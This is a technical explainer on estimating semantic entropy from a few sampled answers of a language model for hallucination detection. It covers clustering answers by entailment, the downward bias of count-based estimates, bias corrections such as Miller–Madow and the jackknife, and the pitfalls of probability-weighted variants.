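# Estimating semantic entropy from a few samples, and sampling so that no likely meaning is missed

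## What semantic entropy is and what has to be estimated

Semantic entropy measures how widely a language model's answers to one question spread over different meanings. It is low when repeated answers agree in substance, whatever their wording, and high when they don't. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* to predict which of a model's answers are unreliable. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) revised the method to detect a narrower fault they call confabulation, in which an answer is both wrong and arbitrary, changing with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D (incorrect) on the next.

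Nobody can compute the semantic entropy of a real model exactly. Researchers estimate it from a handful of sampled answers, usually about ten.

### From strings to meanings

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling routine draws one of them at random. The probability of a whole string $s$ of $N$ tokens, given the prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities along the way:

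$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x).$$

Since the draws are random, the same question yields different strings on different runs. Shannon entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, is the standard measure of a probability distribution's spread. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and, for a given number of outcomes, highest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 0.69 nats.

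Kuhn and colleagues use a small example to show why entropy over strings is the wrong measure here. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these strings is 0.94 nats. A second model that answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with the same probabilities has the same entropy, although it is wrong half the time and the first model only one time in ten. Merging the two strings that mean Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the first model's entropy to 0.33 nats, while the second model's stays at 0.94.

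The difference of about 0.6 nats is the average entropy of the wording within each meaning, because entropy over strings always equals entropy over meanings plus this average. This average grows with the number of ways to phrase an answer, so a model that always gives the same answer in different words can have a high string entropy.

A meaning class $c$ is a set of strings that say the same thing in reply to the prompt. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its strings, and semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of the classes:

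$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x).$$

### Sampling, grouping, computing

The estimation procedure has three steps, and it has kept the same outline since 2023.

The analyst first samples several answers from one model to one prompt, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten at temperature 1. Temperature divides the model's token scores before sampling, so higher values flatten the distribution. They choose each token from the 50 most likely tokens, restricted further to the smallest set that holds 90% of the probability. They also sample one more answer at temperature 0.1, treat it as the model's best attempt, and grade it as right or wrong, so the correctness label comes from a different answer than the ones used to estimate entropy.

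The next step is to group the answers by meaning. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers go into the same class if each entails the other. The test has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own entails nothing, but as a reply to the question about France it entails "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues use DeBERTa-large, a comparatively small model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. Farquhar and colleagues get better agreement with human raters by prompting GPT-3.5, and use that for sentence-length answers. The algorithm takes the answers in turn and compares each with the first member of every existing class. If the answer matches none of them, it starts a new class. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons.

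This works well on short factual answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets and found the classifier right on 92.7% of them for TriviaQA (trivia questions) and about 95% for CoQA (questions about a supplied passage). OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), the Oxford research group's blog post on the 2024 paper, mentions that the system merged "brain" with "central nervous system" in reply to a question about encephalitis where the two are different answers, which lowers the entropy. In another case the system separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as launch dates for a television service, which raised the entropy. Real classifiers also break the rule that if A matches B and B matches C then A matches C, so the classes can depend on the order in which the algorithm processes the answers.

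The last step is to estimate the probability of each class and put the estimates into the entropy formula. The simplest estimate is the class's share of the sample, so a class with six of ten answers gets 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues call the result discrete semantic entropy, and computing it requires only the text of the answers. The alternative is to add up the model's probabilities for the sampled strings in each class and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.

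### What the number describes

$SE(x)$ is defined only when the model, prompt, sampling settings and grouping rule are fixed. Changing any of them can change its true value. For example, raising the temperature changes the distribution of answers, so estimates made at two temperatures are estimates of two different quantities.

The grouping rule is the least obvious item on that list. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments*, stress that an analyst can't observe the meanings and has only a judge's verdicts on pairs of answers. They assume that every answer has one true meaning and that the judge is noisy, so wrong verdicts contribute to estimation error. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, take the classes as given, which in effect makes the rule part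 of the definition. They acknowledge that a judge that too often separates equivalent answers can push the final estimate up, even when the entropy formula by itself underestimates. The launch-date example shows why the second convention is convenient. Whether a year and a full date count as the same answer depends on what the questioner wanted, so there may be no true grouping for the judge to get wrong.

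Semantic entropy can exceed 1 and is computed without reference to the facts, so it is also not a probability that the answer is true. Researchers test how well it separates wrong answers from right ones, usually with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (Kuhn and colleagues print the definition with right and wrong exchanged.) Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over strings, across 30 combinations of task and model.

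That average covers errors of different kinds, and semantic entropy misses some of them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question and picked out the wrong answers that all 15 samples repeated in substance. With the model Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on errors that varied between samples. Part of the gap comes from the selection, since a measure of disagreement can hardly flag answers chosen for their agreement. Tan and colleagues also found that the number of these consistent errors stays level or rises slightly as models grow, while the varying errors become rarer. Even without selection by agreement, semantic entropy does poorly on questions built around popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of such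 questions, with five samples per question. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the *Nature* paper, Farquhar said the method would not catch consistent mistakes.

Newer models may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Many of the individual differences are statistically uncertain, so the evidence is that all ten go in the same direction. The study matched final answers exactly and did not group them by entailment, but the implication for semantic entropy is fairly direct: if errors match more often, fewer of them show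 up as disagreement.

High entropy can also be misleading. McCabe and colleagues compiled a set of questions with up to 722 acceptable answers that differ in meaning. A model that gives a different correct answer every time will have high semantic entropy on such a question without making any errors.

### Why the exact sum is out of reach, and why ten samples

The definition sums over every string the model could produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, and each would have to be assigned to a meaning class before the sum could be computed. The number of classes is also unknown. Sampling avoids the full sum by drawing strings in proportion to their probability, so likely strings tend to appear, but unlikely ones may not.

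Each extra sample requires another run of the model and more comparisons. OATML puts the total at roughly ten times the computation of a single answer, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) gives this as its reason for seeking estimators that need fewer samples. The practice of drawing ten samples goes back to Kuhn and colleagues, who tried up to 20 per question on CoQA with three model sizes and found no significant improvement beyond ten. Farquhar and colleagues also chose ten for sentence-length answers, and McCabe and colleagues call it the "typical" size, but OATML considers about five plenty.

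In the original test, Kuhn and colleagues measured how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the questions. If every estimate were half a nat too low, the AUROC would not change. Ten samples may therefore be enough to rank questions but too few to estimate the entropy accurately. For a real model, there is no known true value to check an estimate against, so McCabe and colleagues had to use an estimate from 100 samples instead.

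### A worked example and the terms for its errors

An invented distribution avoids that difficulty because its entropy is known. Suppose a model's answers to a question fall into six meaning classes, A to F, and an analyst who does not know the class probabilities samples ten answers.

| Meaning class | True probability | Contribution to entropy (nats) | Answers in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.347 | 6 |
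| B | 0.20 | 0.322 | 2 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.230 | 1 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.230 | 1 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.43 | 10 |

The true semantic entropy is about 1.43 nats, slightly more than that of four equally likely meanings. The analyst sees only the counts 6, 2, 1 and 1.

An estimator is a rule that turns such a sample into a number. A plug-in estimate applies the entropy formula to estimated class probabilities as if they were the true ones. Both methods described above, which estimate those probabilities from counts or from the model's own probabilities, give plug-in estimates. Another ten answers would give different counts and probably a different result. An estimator's bias is its average error over many repeated samples, and its variance is the average squared distance of its results from their own mean. The mean squared error, a common overall score,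 equals the squared bias plus the variance. Reducing one tends to increase the other. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, note that the count-based plug-in estimate is biased downwards, that no estimator is unbiased for every distribution, and that methods with little bias can have high variance.

The downward bias is related to classes E and F, which do not appear in the sample. The missing mass of a sample is the total probability of all meaning classes absent from it, here 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Coverage is one minus the missing mass, here 0.90, which is the probability that an eleventh answer would fall into a class already seen. McCabe and colleagues instead define coverage as the share of classes seen, here four out of six. A class that appears exactly once in the sample, like C or D, is a singleton.

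E and F together have a tenth of the probability but contribute a fifth of the entropy, because the formula multiplies each probability by its negative logarithm, which is larger for rarer outcomes. A meaning that has probability 0.05 is absent from about 60% of samples of ten answers, and such a sample misses two of the six meanings in this distribution on average. McCabe and colleagues make a similar calculation for a distribution in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With ten answers, one should expect to miss at least one meaning if there are more than four.

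## Estimating it by counting answers, and how far the count falls short

If class $c$ holds $n_c$ of the $n$ sampled answers, the count-based estimate puts its share $n_c/n$ into the entropy formula:

$$\widehat{SE}_{\text{count}} = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{n} \log \frac{n_c}{n} = \log n - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} n_c \log n_c,$$

where the sums run over the classes in the sample. The second form is easier by hand because singletons drop out. For the counts 6, 2, 1 and 1 of the worked example it gives 2.303 − (6 log 6 + 2 log 2)/10, or 1.09 nats. The true value is 1.43, so the estimate is 0.34 nats too low, nearly a quarter of the total.

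Almost all of the shortfall in this sample comes from the two meanings that did not turn up, E and F, which would have contributed 0.30 nats. The other 0.04 nats come from class A, which has a share of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Classes B, C and D happen to have exactly the right shares.

### The scores that ten answers can give

The estimate from $n$ answers cannot exceed $\log n$, which it reaches when every answer has a different meaning. For ten answers, this maximum is 2.30 nats. The broadest question in McCabe and colleagues' set allows 722 different answers. A model that gave all of them equally often would have a semantic entropy of 6.58 nats, but the estimate from ten answers would still be at most 2.30 nats.

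Scores below the ceiling are coarse. Ten answers can split into classes in 42 ways, ignoring which class is which, and these splits give only 39 different scores. The counts 4, 3 and 3 have the same score as 6, 2, 1 and 1, although only the second sample has singletons, which suggest that more meanings remain unseen. The lowest score above zero is 0.33, for a split of nine to one. With five answers there are seven possible scores, and the lowest above zero is 0.50.

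The gap above zero matters for questions on which a model is usually consistent. Suppose it gives one meaning with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, so the true entropy is 0.33 nats. All ten answers agree 35% of the time, and the score is then zero, the same as for a question on which the model never varies. Adjusting the scores afterward cannot separate the two questions if the adjustment uses only the counts.

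### Why the average estimate is too low

The same two-meaning question shows where the bias comes from. The score is 0 in 35% of samples, 0.33 in 39%, 0.50 in 19%, and 0.61 or more in the remaining 7%. The rare meaning's share averages 0.1 across samples, which is correct, but the score averages only 0.27, against a true entropy of 0.33.

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. For a concave function, meaning one whose graph bends downwards, the average over a random input is never more than the value at the average input. The function $-x \log x$ is concave, so overestimating a share by some amount raises the score by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) give a short proof in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*. Each class's share equals its true probability on average, so by Jensen's inequality its average contribution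 is too low or at best exact, and the same is true of the sum over all classes. The bias disappears only when the model always gives the same meaning.

This bias already includes the effect of missing meanings, so the two should not be added together. A meaning that never appears in the sample contributes zero to the estimate instead of a positive amount. Averaged over all samples of ten from the six-meaning distribution, missing meanings lower the estimate by 0.37 nats. Because the shares must sum to one, the observed meanings have shares that are too large on average, which raises the estimate by about 0.10 nats. The net bias is −0.28 nats.

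### The size of the bias and of the spread

Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, derives both the bias and the variance from one identity. Write $p_c$ for the true probability of a class and $\hat{p}_c$ for its share of the sample. Then

$$\widehat{SE}_{\text{count}} = -\sum_c \hat{p}_c \log p_c \;-\; \sum_c \hat{p}_c \log \frac{\hat{p}_c}{p_c}.$$

The first term is the average of $-\log p_c$ over the sampled answers, and its expected value is the true entropy. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the sample's shares are from the true probabilities and is never negative. The bias is therefore minus the expected divergence. For the sample of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the two terms are 1.20 and 0.11, and their difference is again 1.09.

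When the shares are close to the true probabilities, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c (\hat{p}_c - p_c)^2 / p_c$. The variance of a share is $p_c(1-p_c)/n$, so each class adds $(1-p_c)/2n$ to the average. Summing over $K$ meanings gives the first-order bias, while the first term of the identity supplies the approximate variance:

$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{K-1}{2n}, \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_c p_c (\log p_c)^2 - SE^2\Big].$$

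With six meanings and ten answers, the bias is −5/20, or −0.25 nats. The bracketed term is about 0.675, so the variance is 0.0675 and the standard deviation is 0.26 nats. The bias and standard deviation are about the same size, and together they produce a typical error of nearly 0.4 nats in estimating an entropy of 1.43 nats.

More data reduces both the bias and the scatter of the estimate, but averaging estimates from separate batches reduces only the scatter. Averaging the estimates from ten batches of ten answers gives about 1.15 nats, because every batch has the same bias, while pooling the same hundred answers into one estimate gives about 1.40. An error bar that reflects only scatter can therefore be narrow and still exclude the true value. Paninski warns that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error of the common entropy estimators.

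Paninski also proves that the bias shrinks with every added sample. For the six-meaning distribution, the average estimate rises from 0.93 nats with five answers to 1.15 with ten, so scores from different sample sizes are not comparable, even for the same model.

### Where the first-order formula fails

For an invented distribution, the bias can be calculated exactly, because the number of answers in any one class follows a binomial distribution and the average estimate is a finite sum. The web page *Estimation of information-theoretic quantities and discrete distributions* has code that does this for any discrete distribution. The table compares the formula with the exact bias for ten answers, in nats.

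| Distribution over meanings | True entropy | First-order bias | Exact bias | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, at 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Four, equally likely | 1.39 | −0.15 | −0.17 | 1.22 |
| Six, as in the worked example | 1.43 | −0.25 | −0.28 | 1.15 |
| Ten, equally likely | 2.30 | −0.45 | −0.53 | 1.77 |
| Fifty, equally likely | 3.91 | −2.45 | −1.73 | 2.18 |

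The formula is reasonably accurate for up to ten meanings but fails at fifty. Paninski proves the formula for the case where even the rarest meaning is expected to appear many times in the sample. In the worked example, classes E and F each have an expected count of half an answer, so the close agreement there is partly luck. Paninski also proves that the bias is never below $-\log(1 + (K-1)/n)$. For fifty meanings and ten answers this limit is −1.77, so the formula's value of −2.45 is impossible.

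The formula also counts all meanings equally, however rare. Adding a meaning with a probability of one in a million changes the true entropy by about 0.00001 nats and barely changes the average estimate, but it changes the predicted first-order bias by 0.05. A language model sampled without truncation gives every token some probability, so counting every possible meaning makes $K$ enormous and the formula useless. The formula makes sense only when a few meanings hold nearly all the probability and $K$ counts just those.

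The variance formula also fails when all meanings are equally likely. It gives zero, although ten draws from four equally likely meanings won't produce the same counts every time.

The bias can change how questions rank by entropy, because its size depends on how the probability is distributed across meanings. In the table, four equally likely meanings have a slightly lower true entropy than the six in the worked example but a higher average estimate, 1.22 against 1.15. The count-based estimate therefore tends to rank a question with a few common meanings above one with a long tail of rare meanings, even when the second has the higher true entropy.

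### Adding the bias back

The Miller–Madow correction, from the 1950s, adds $(K-1)/2n$ to the estimate to offset a bias of about $-(K-1)/2n$. With the true $K$ of six, it raises the worked example's estimate from 1.09 to 1.34 nats, and averaged over many such samples it would leave a bias of only −0.03.

The analyst doesn't know $K$, however. Arora and colleagues define the correction with $K$ as the full number of possible outcomes. Paninski uses the number that appear in the sample, which the analyst can count from the answers alone. The sample in the worked example contains four meanings, so the correction is 3/20 and the result is 1.24. Ten answers from this distribution contain four of the six meanings on average, and the correction then removes about half of the bias. Setting $K$ too high also causes error. With $K$ set to fifty, the corrected estimate would be 3.54 nats, about two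 and a half times the true value.

The observed-count version adds too little in the cases that most need correcting. If all ten answers differ, it adds only 0.45 nats, and it never adds more than half a nat at any sample size. It adds nothing when all ten agree, so the zero estimates discussed above stay at zero.

The jackknife, a general method for reducing bias, does not need $K$. It recomputes the estimate with each answer left out in turn and uses the average drop to extrapolate upwards. On the worked example it gives 1.35 nats. Paninski shows that when samples are very scarce relative to the number of outcomes, the jackknife recovers about one nat however large the shortfall, twice as much as Miller–Madow.

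Arora and colleagues compared these and other estimators on simulated data, drawing 1,000 random distributions for each number of outcomes. With ten samples, Miller–Madow had the lowest mean squared error for five outcomes, the jackknife for ten, and a method that corrects for estimated coverage for 100 and 1,000. The uncorrected plug-in estimate had the lowest error in only one of the 20 combinations of outcome count and sample size. That combination was ten outcomes with 10,000 samples, where almost any method works.

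### Why no correction is right for every distribution

Paninski's paper is the standard reference for the result that no entropy estimator is unbiased for every distribution, and his analysis of the bias also explains why. The probability of drawing a particular sequence of $n$ answers is a product of $n$ class probabilities. An estimator assigns a number to each sequence, so its average over all sequences is a weighted sum of these products, which is a polynomial in the class probabilities of degree at most $n$. Entropy is a sum of terms of the form $-p \log p$, which no polynomial equals over a whole range of $p$, so every estimator's average must differ from the true entropy for some distributions.

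Rare meanings are the hardest to get right, because the curve $-p \log p$ rises infinitely steeply at $p = 0$, which no polynomial can do.

A polynomial can still come close, and Paninski shows that some estimators have a much smaller worst-case bias than the three discussed so far. Their coefficients are large and alternate in sign, so the estimates vary widely from sample to sample. He therefore proposes an estimator that minimises an upper bound on squared bias plus variance. In a test with 50 samples and 200 possible outcomes, its largest error was about half that of the jackknife and a fifth that of the plug-in estimate. This method also requires the number of possible outcomes as an input.

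The apparent counterexample in *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* (Grassberger, 2021) is a family of estimators that can have zero bias and finite variance, but only when tuned using the outcome probabilities. Each outcome has its own parameter, and the bias vanishes when that parameter equals $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the outcome's probability. For a fair coin the right setting is 1. With three tosses per sample, the estimates at this setting averaged within a hundredth of a percent of the true entropy, while the plug-in estimate averaged 69% of it. But as Grassberger acknowledges, anyone who knows the probabilities can compute the entropy directly. The correct setting can also make the variance too large for the estimator to be usable. For two outcomes with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 and samples of 100, zero bias requires a parameter of 3 for the rarer outcome, but the variance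 exploded once that parameter passed 1.4.

McCabe and colleagues mention one more exception, an unbiased estimator by Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann, and set it aside because it does not account for meanings that are absent from the sample.

Every estimate of semantic entropy from ten answers depends on an assumption about the meanings missing from the sample. The plain count assumes there are none. A correction replaces this with another assumption, usually a better one, but the sample alone can't show that the result is unbiased. Anyone reporting a corrected value should name the correction and give the value of $K$ if the correction uses it.

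### How large the shortfall is with real models

McCabe and colleagues measured the underestimation on five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They used four question sets: HotpotQA, whose questions come with supporting context; SQuAD 2.0, which asks about passages; BioASQ, a biomedical set with up to 15 reference answers per question; and POTATO, their own set of questions with many acceptable answers. For each question, they computed the count-based estimate from 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 answers at temperature 1, then divided it by the probability-weighted estimate from 100 answers, which served as the reference value. The average ratio across questions was below one at the sample sizes people normally use, and it rose towards one as the sample grew. They left out questions with a reference value of zero, so the averages cover only questions on which the model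 showed some variation.

Their mean squared errors for the count-based estimate at ten answers are as follows.

| Question set | Gemma-2 (9B) | Gemma-3 (12B) | Llama-3.1 (8B) | Mistral-v0.3 (7B) | Phi-3.5 (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| POTATO | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 1.71 | 1.91 |
| BioASQ | 1.64 | 1.79 | 1.68 | 2.04 | 1.82 |

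The square roots of these figures give typical errors, which, if the logarithms are natural, range from 0.3 nats for Gemma-3 on HotpotQA to 1.4 nats for Mistral on BioASQ. The latter is very large for a score that can't exceed 2.30. The 95% margins are at most 0.04 except on POTATO, which has only 131 questions and margins of up to 0.15. The reference value is a plug-in estimate and probably somewhat low, so the true errors may be larger.

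Sampling noise can't explain most of the error in the BioASQ figures. Paninski quotes a bound by Antos and Kontoyiannis under which the variance of the plug-in estimate is at most $(\log n)^2/n$ for any distribution, or 0.53 for ten answers. If we treat the reference value as fixed, at least two-thirds of the smallest BioASQ error must come from bias. McCabe and Huang saw the same pattern in simulations of ten draws from each of 72 distributions with known entropy. When there were more classes than draws, the plug-in estimate had high bias and low variance.

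This situation can arise with ordinary questions. The limit of four meanings that McCabe and colleagues calculated for ten answers assumes Zipf's law, under which the meaning ranked $r$ has a probability proportional to $1/r$. With $K$ meanings, the expected count of the rarest one among $n$ answers is $n/(K H_K)$, where $H_K = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$. For ten answers, this is 1.2 with four meanings and falls below one, to 0.88, with five. Their criterion concerns only the rarest meaning, but counting all the missing meanings gives a similar result, since ten answers miss 0.5 meanings on average when there are four and 1.0 when there are five. Zipf's law is borrowed from models of how common different species are, and nobody has shown that a language model's answers follow it. Ten answers would cover five meanings more easily if the distribution were flatter, and less easily if its tail contained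 rarer meanings.

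## Weighting answers by their probability

If a model reports its token probabilities, the probability-weighted estimate can use them in place of the counts. Each answer $s_i$ gets a weight $w(s_i)$, normally its probability $p(s_i \mid x)$, and a class's estimated probability is its share of the total weight:

$$\hat p(c) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i \in c} w(s_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(s_i)}.$$

These shares then go into the entropy formula. With equal weights, the result is the count-based estimate.

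The method has several names. McCabe and Huang call it white-box semantic entropy. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) classify it as gray-box because it needs the model's probabilities but not its hidden states. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) reserves "semantic entropy" for the weighted version and calls the count-based version cluster-assignment entropy.

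Papers also use different formulas. They may add a repeated answer's probability once or every time the answer appears, may use raw or length-normalised probabilities, and may or may not divide by the total. These choices can matter more than the bias of the plain count.

### Many wordings for one meaning

The entropy formula needs the probability of each meaning, which can be estimated from the meaning's share of ten sampled answers or from the model's probabilities for those answers. The model's probability for each string is exact, but using it may not give a better estimate, because a small sample usually contains only a few of the wordings that a meaning can have.

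Suppose meaning A has probability 0.6, spread evenly over 60 wordings with probability 0.01 each, and meaning B has probability 0.4 and only one wording. An analyst samples ten answers and gets six for A, all worded differently, and four identical answers for B. Counting answers gives A a probability of 0.60, which is correct. The six A wordings have a total probability of 0.06 and the B wording has 0.40, so adding the probability of each distinct wording once gives A 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13. Adding B's probability all four times gives A 0.06/1.66, or about 0.04.

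The true entropy is 0.67 nats, and counting gives the same value here. The sum over distinct strings gives 0.39 nats, and the sum with duplicates gives 0.16.

A larger sample helps only if the analyst removes duplicates. The sum over distinct strings then gradually takes in all of A's wordings, although it needs many answers to do so: A's estimated probability is about 0.49 after 100 answers and 0.59 after 300. With duplicates kept, it stays at 0.04 however many answers the analyst draws. In a large sample, a string with probability $p(s)$ appears about $n\,p(s)$ times and adds $p(s)$ each time, so its total contribution is proportional to $p(s)^2$. The estimate therefore tends to the class's share of squared string probabilities:

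$$\hat p(c) \;\to\; \frac{\sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)^2}{\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)^2}.$$

This estimate equals the class's true probability only when the answers drawn from each class have the same average string probability. Otherwise it gives too much weight to meanings that the model tends to express in one fixed way.

As written, published formulas often keep duplicate answers. *Semantic Energy* (2025) divides each answer's raw probability by the sum over all the sampled answers, then adds the results within each class. McCabe and colleagues' formula also sums over the sampled answers. If code follows either formula literally, its estimates will converge to the squared version.

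Raw weights can also make the entropy estimate too high. Suppose meaning A has probability 0.9, spread evenly over 90 wordings, and meaning B has probability 0.1 in a single wording. A sample of nine different A answers and one B answer then gives the meanings weights of 0.09 and 0.10. The resulting estimate is 0.69 nats, more than twice the true value of 0.33. Jensen's inequality shows that the count-based estimate is too low on average, but the argument doesn't apply to raw weights because it requires shares that are correct on average.

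### Length-normalised weights

The probability of a string shrinks with every token, so raw weights also favour short answers. The common remedy is to replace the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean:

$$\bar p(s \mid x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x)\Big).$$

Kuhn and colleagues use length normalisation in some of their experiments. They interpret it as assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length, and acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification. It had a large effect on their results for CoQA, where some answers are longer, and none for TriviaQA, where the reference answers are single words or very short phrases.

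The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities is a typical probability per token, and it varies far less between answers than the probability of the whole string. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) lists length-normalised values for several dozen answers, all between about 0.25 and 0.79. A sentence that dates the signing of the Declaration of Independence to July 4, 1776 has a value of 0.793, and the same sentence with August 2 has 0.656. These values differ by a factor of 1.2, but if both sentences have twelve tokens, their raw probabilities differ by a factor of about ten.

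When the weights are this nearly equal, the estimate is close to what counting the answers would give. Suppose the A answers in the first example have ten tokens each and the B answer has two. Their length-normalised weights are $0.01^{1/10}$ and $0.4^{1/2}$, both about 0.63. The true probability of A is 0.60. The table gives the estimates from the ten answers and in the limit of a very large sample.

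| Weight of an answer | Duplicates kept, ten answers | Duplicates kept, limit | Duplicates removed, ten answers | Duplicates removed, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Raw probability | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Length-normalised | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Whether to remove duplicates therefore depends on the weights. The analyst must remove them when weighting by raw probability, because the weight already accounts for how often a string appears. Length-normalised weights don't account for this, so the duplicates have to stay. Without them, the estimate for A is roughly the share of distinct wordings that belong to A, which is six out of seven in the sample and 60 out of 61 in the limit.

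### Leaving out the division

Some versions don't divide by the total weight, so the class totals need not sum to one and the "entropy" can be negative. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formula that adds up the length-normalised weights within each class and puts the totals directly into the entropy formula. For the ten answers above, the totals are 3.79 and 2.53, and the result is −7.4. The survey's count-based formula divides each class's size by the number of classes, when it should divide by the number of answers.

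The main text of *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) describes summing the response probabilities within each class, then computing the entropy over those sums. That description fits several of the variants above.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) deliberately does not divide each class's total probability by the sum of the totals. If a model's probability is spread over many different answers, every sampled class may have a tiny total, but dividing by the sum would still give one of them a large share and make the model look confident. The paper therefore uses the unnormalised totals from samples of 20 answers and discards classes whose total is 0.1 or less.

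The concern is reasonable, but a meaning can also have a low total because it has many wordings. In the sample of ten above, A's total is 0.06, so this threshold would discard the more probable of the two meanings. The paper's defense of the threshold is that such a class makes up less than 0.5% of the total over all classes. But twenty probabilities cannot add up to more than 20, so the share is at least 0.5%, and it can be much larger when the answers have low probabilities.

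### Whether the name "Rao-Blackwellized" fits

The weighted estimate is often called "Rao-Blackwellized", after a theorem about reducing variance. Rao-Blackwellizing an estimator means replacing a random quantity in it with that quantity's expected value, given part of the information in the sample. This leaves the estimator's average unchanged and cannot increase its variance.

If the first token of an answer determined its meaning, the analyst could add up the model's probabilities for all first tokens that lead to A and get A's probability with no sampling error. Replacing the count with this sum would be a true Rao-Blackwell step, since both have the same average.

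The weighted sum does not calculate such an expected value, and it changes the average. The count gives A a probability of 0.60 on average, while the sum with duplicates tends to 0.04. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the weighted estimate is better than the count. McCabe and colleagues, who take the formula from Farquhar and colleagues, put the name in quotation marks and write "so-called" before it. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses the name without qualification.

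### The dispute over the original estimator

The 2023 method had a separate problem, in how it combined the class probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues approximated semantic entropy as

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log p(C_i \mid x),$$

where $C_1, C_2, \dots$ are the classes found in the sample and $|C|$ is their number. They described this as an unbiased estimator.

Even with known probabilities, averaging $-\log p$ is unbiased only if each class is counted as often as it is drawn. This formula counts every observed class once, so a meaning with one answer has the same weight as a meaning with nine. Aichberger and colleagues inspected the original code and objected that it treats the classes as if they had been sampled from the class distribution. Only the strings were sampled, and the code then listed each of their classes once.

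The six-meaning distribution from the worked example has a true entropy of 1.43 nats. Even if the analyst knew all six class probabilities exactly, the unweighted average would be 2.15, which is above the maximum of 1.79 for any distribution over six classes. More samples therefore cannot correct the error. Adding a seventh meaning with a probability of one in a million would raise the average to 3.8, although the true entropy would hardly change.

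Aichberger and colleagues instead multiply each class's $-\log p$ by its estimated probability, which gives the ordinary plug-in formula. They tested both formulas on OPT models, an open family of language models from 2022, with ten answers per question. The first answer came from beam search, which looks for a highly probable string, and the rest came from ordinary sampling. The table shows the AUROC with the original formula and then with the weighted one.

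| OPT model | TruthfulQA | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | 0.405 → 0.846 | 0.717 → 0.744 | 0.781 → 0.804 |
| 6.7B | 0.512 → 0.781 | 0.739 → 0.764 | 0.803 → 0.822 |
| 13B | 0.453 → 0.896 | 0.743 → 0.758 | 0.824 → 0.838 |
| 30B | 0.438 → 0.864 | 0.745 → 0.767 | 0.817 → 0.831 |

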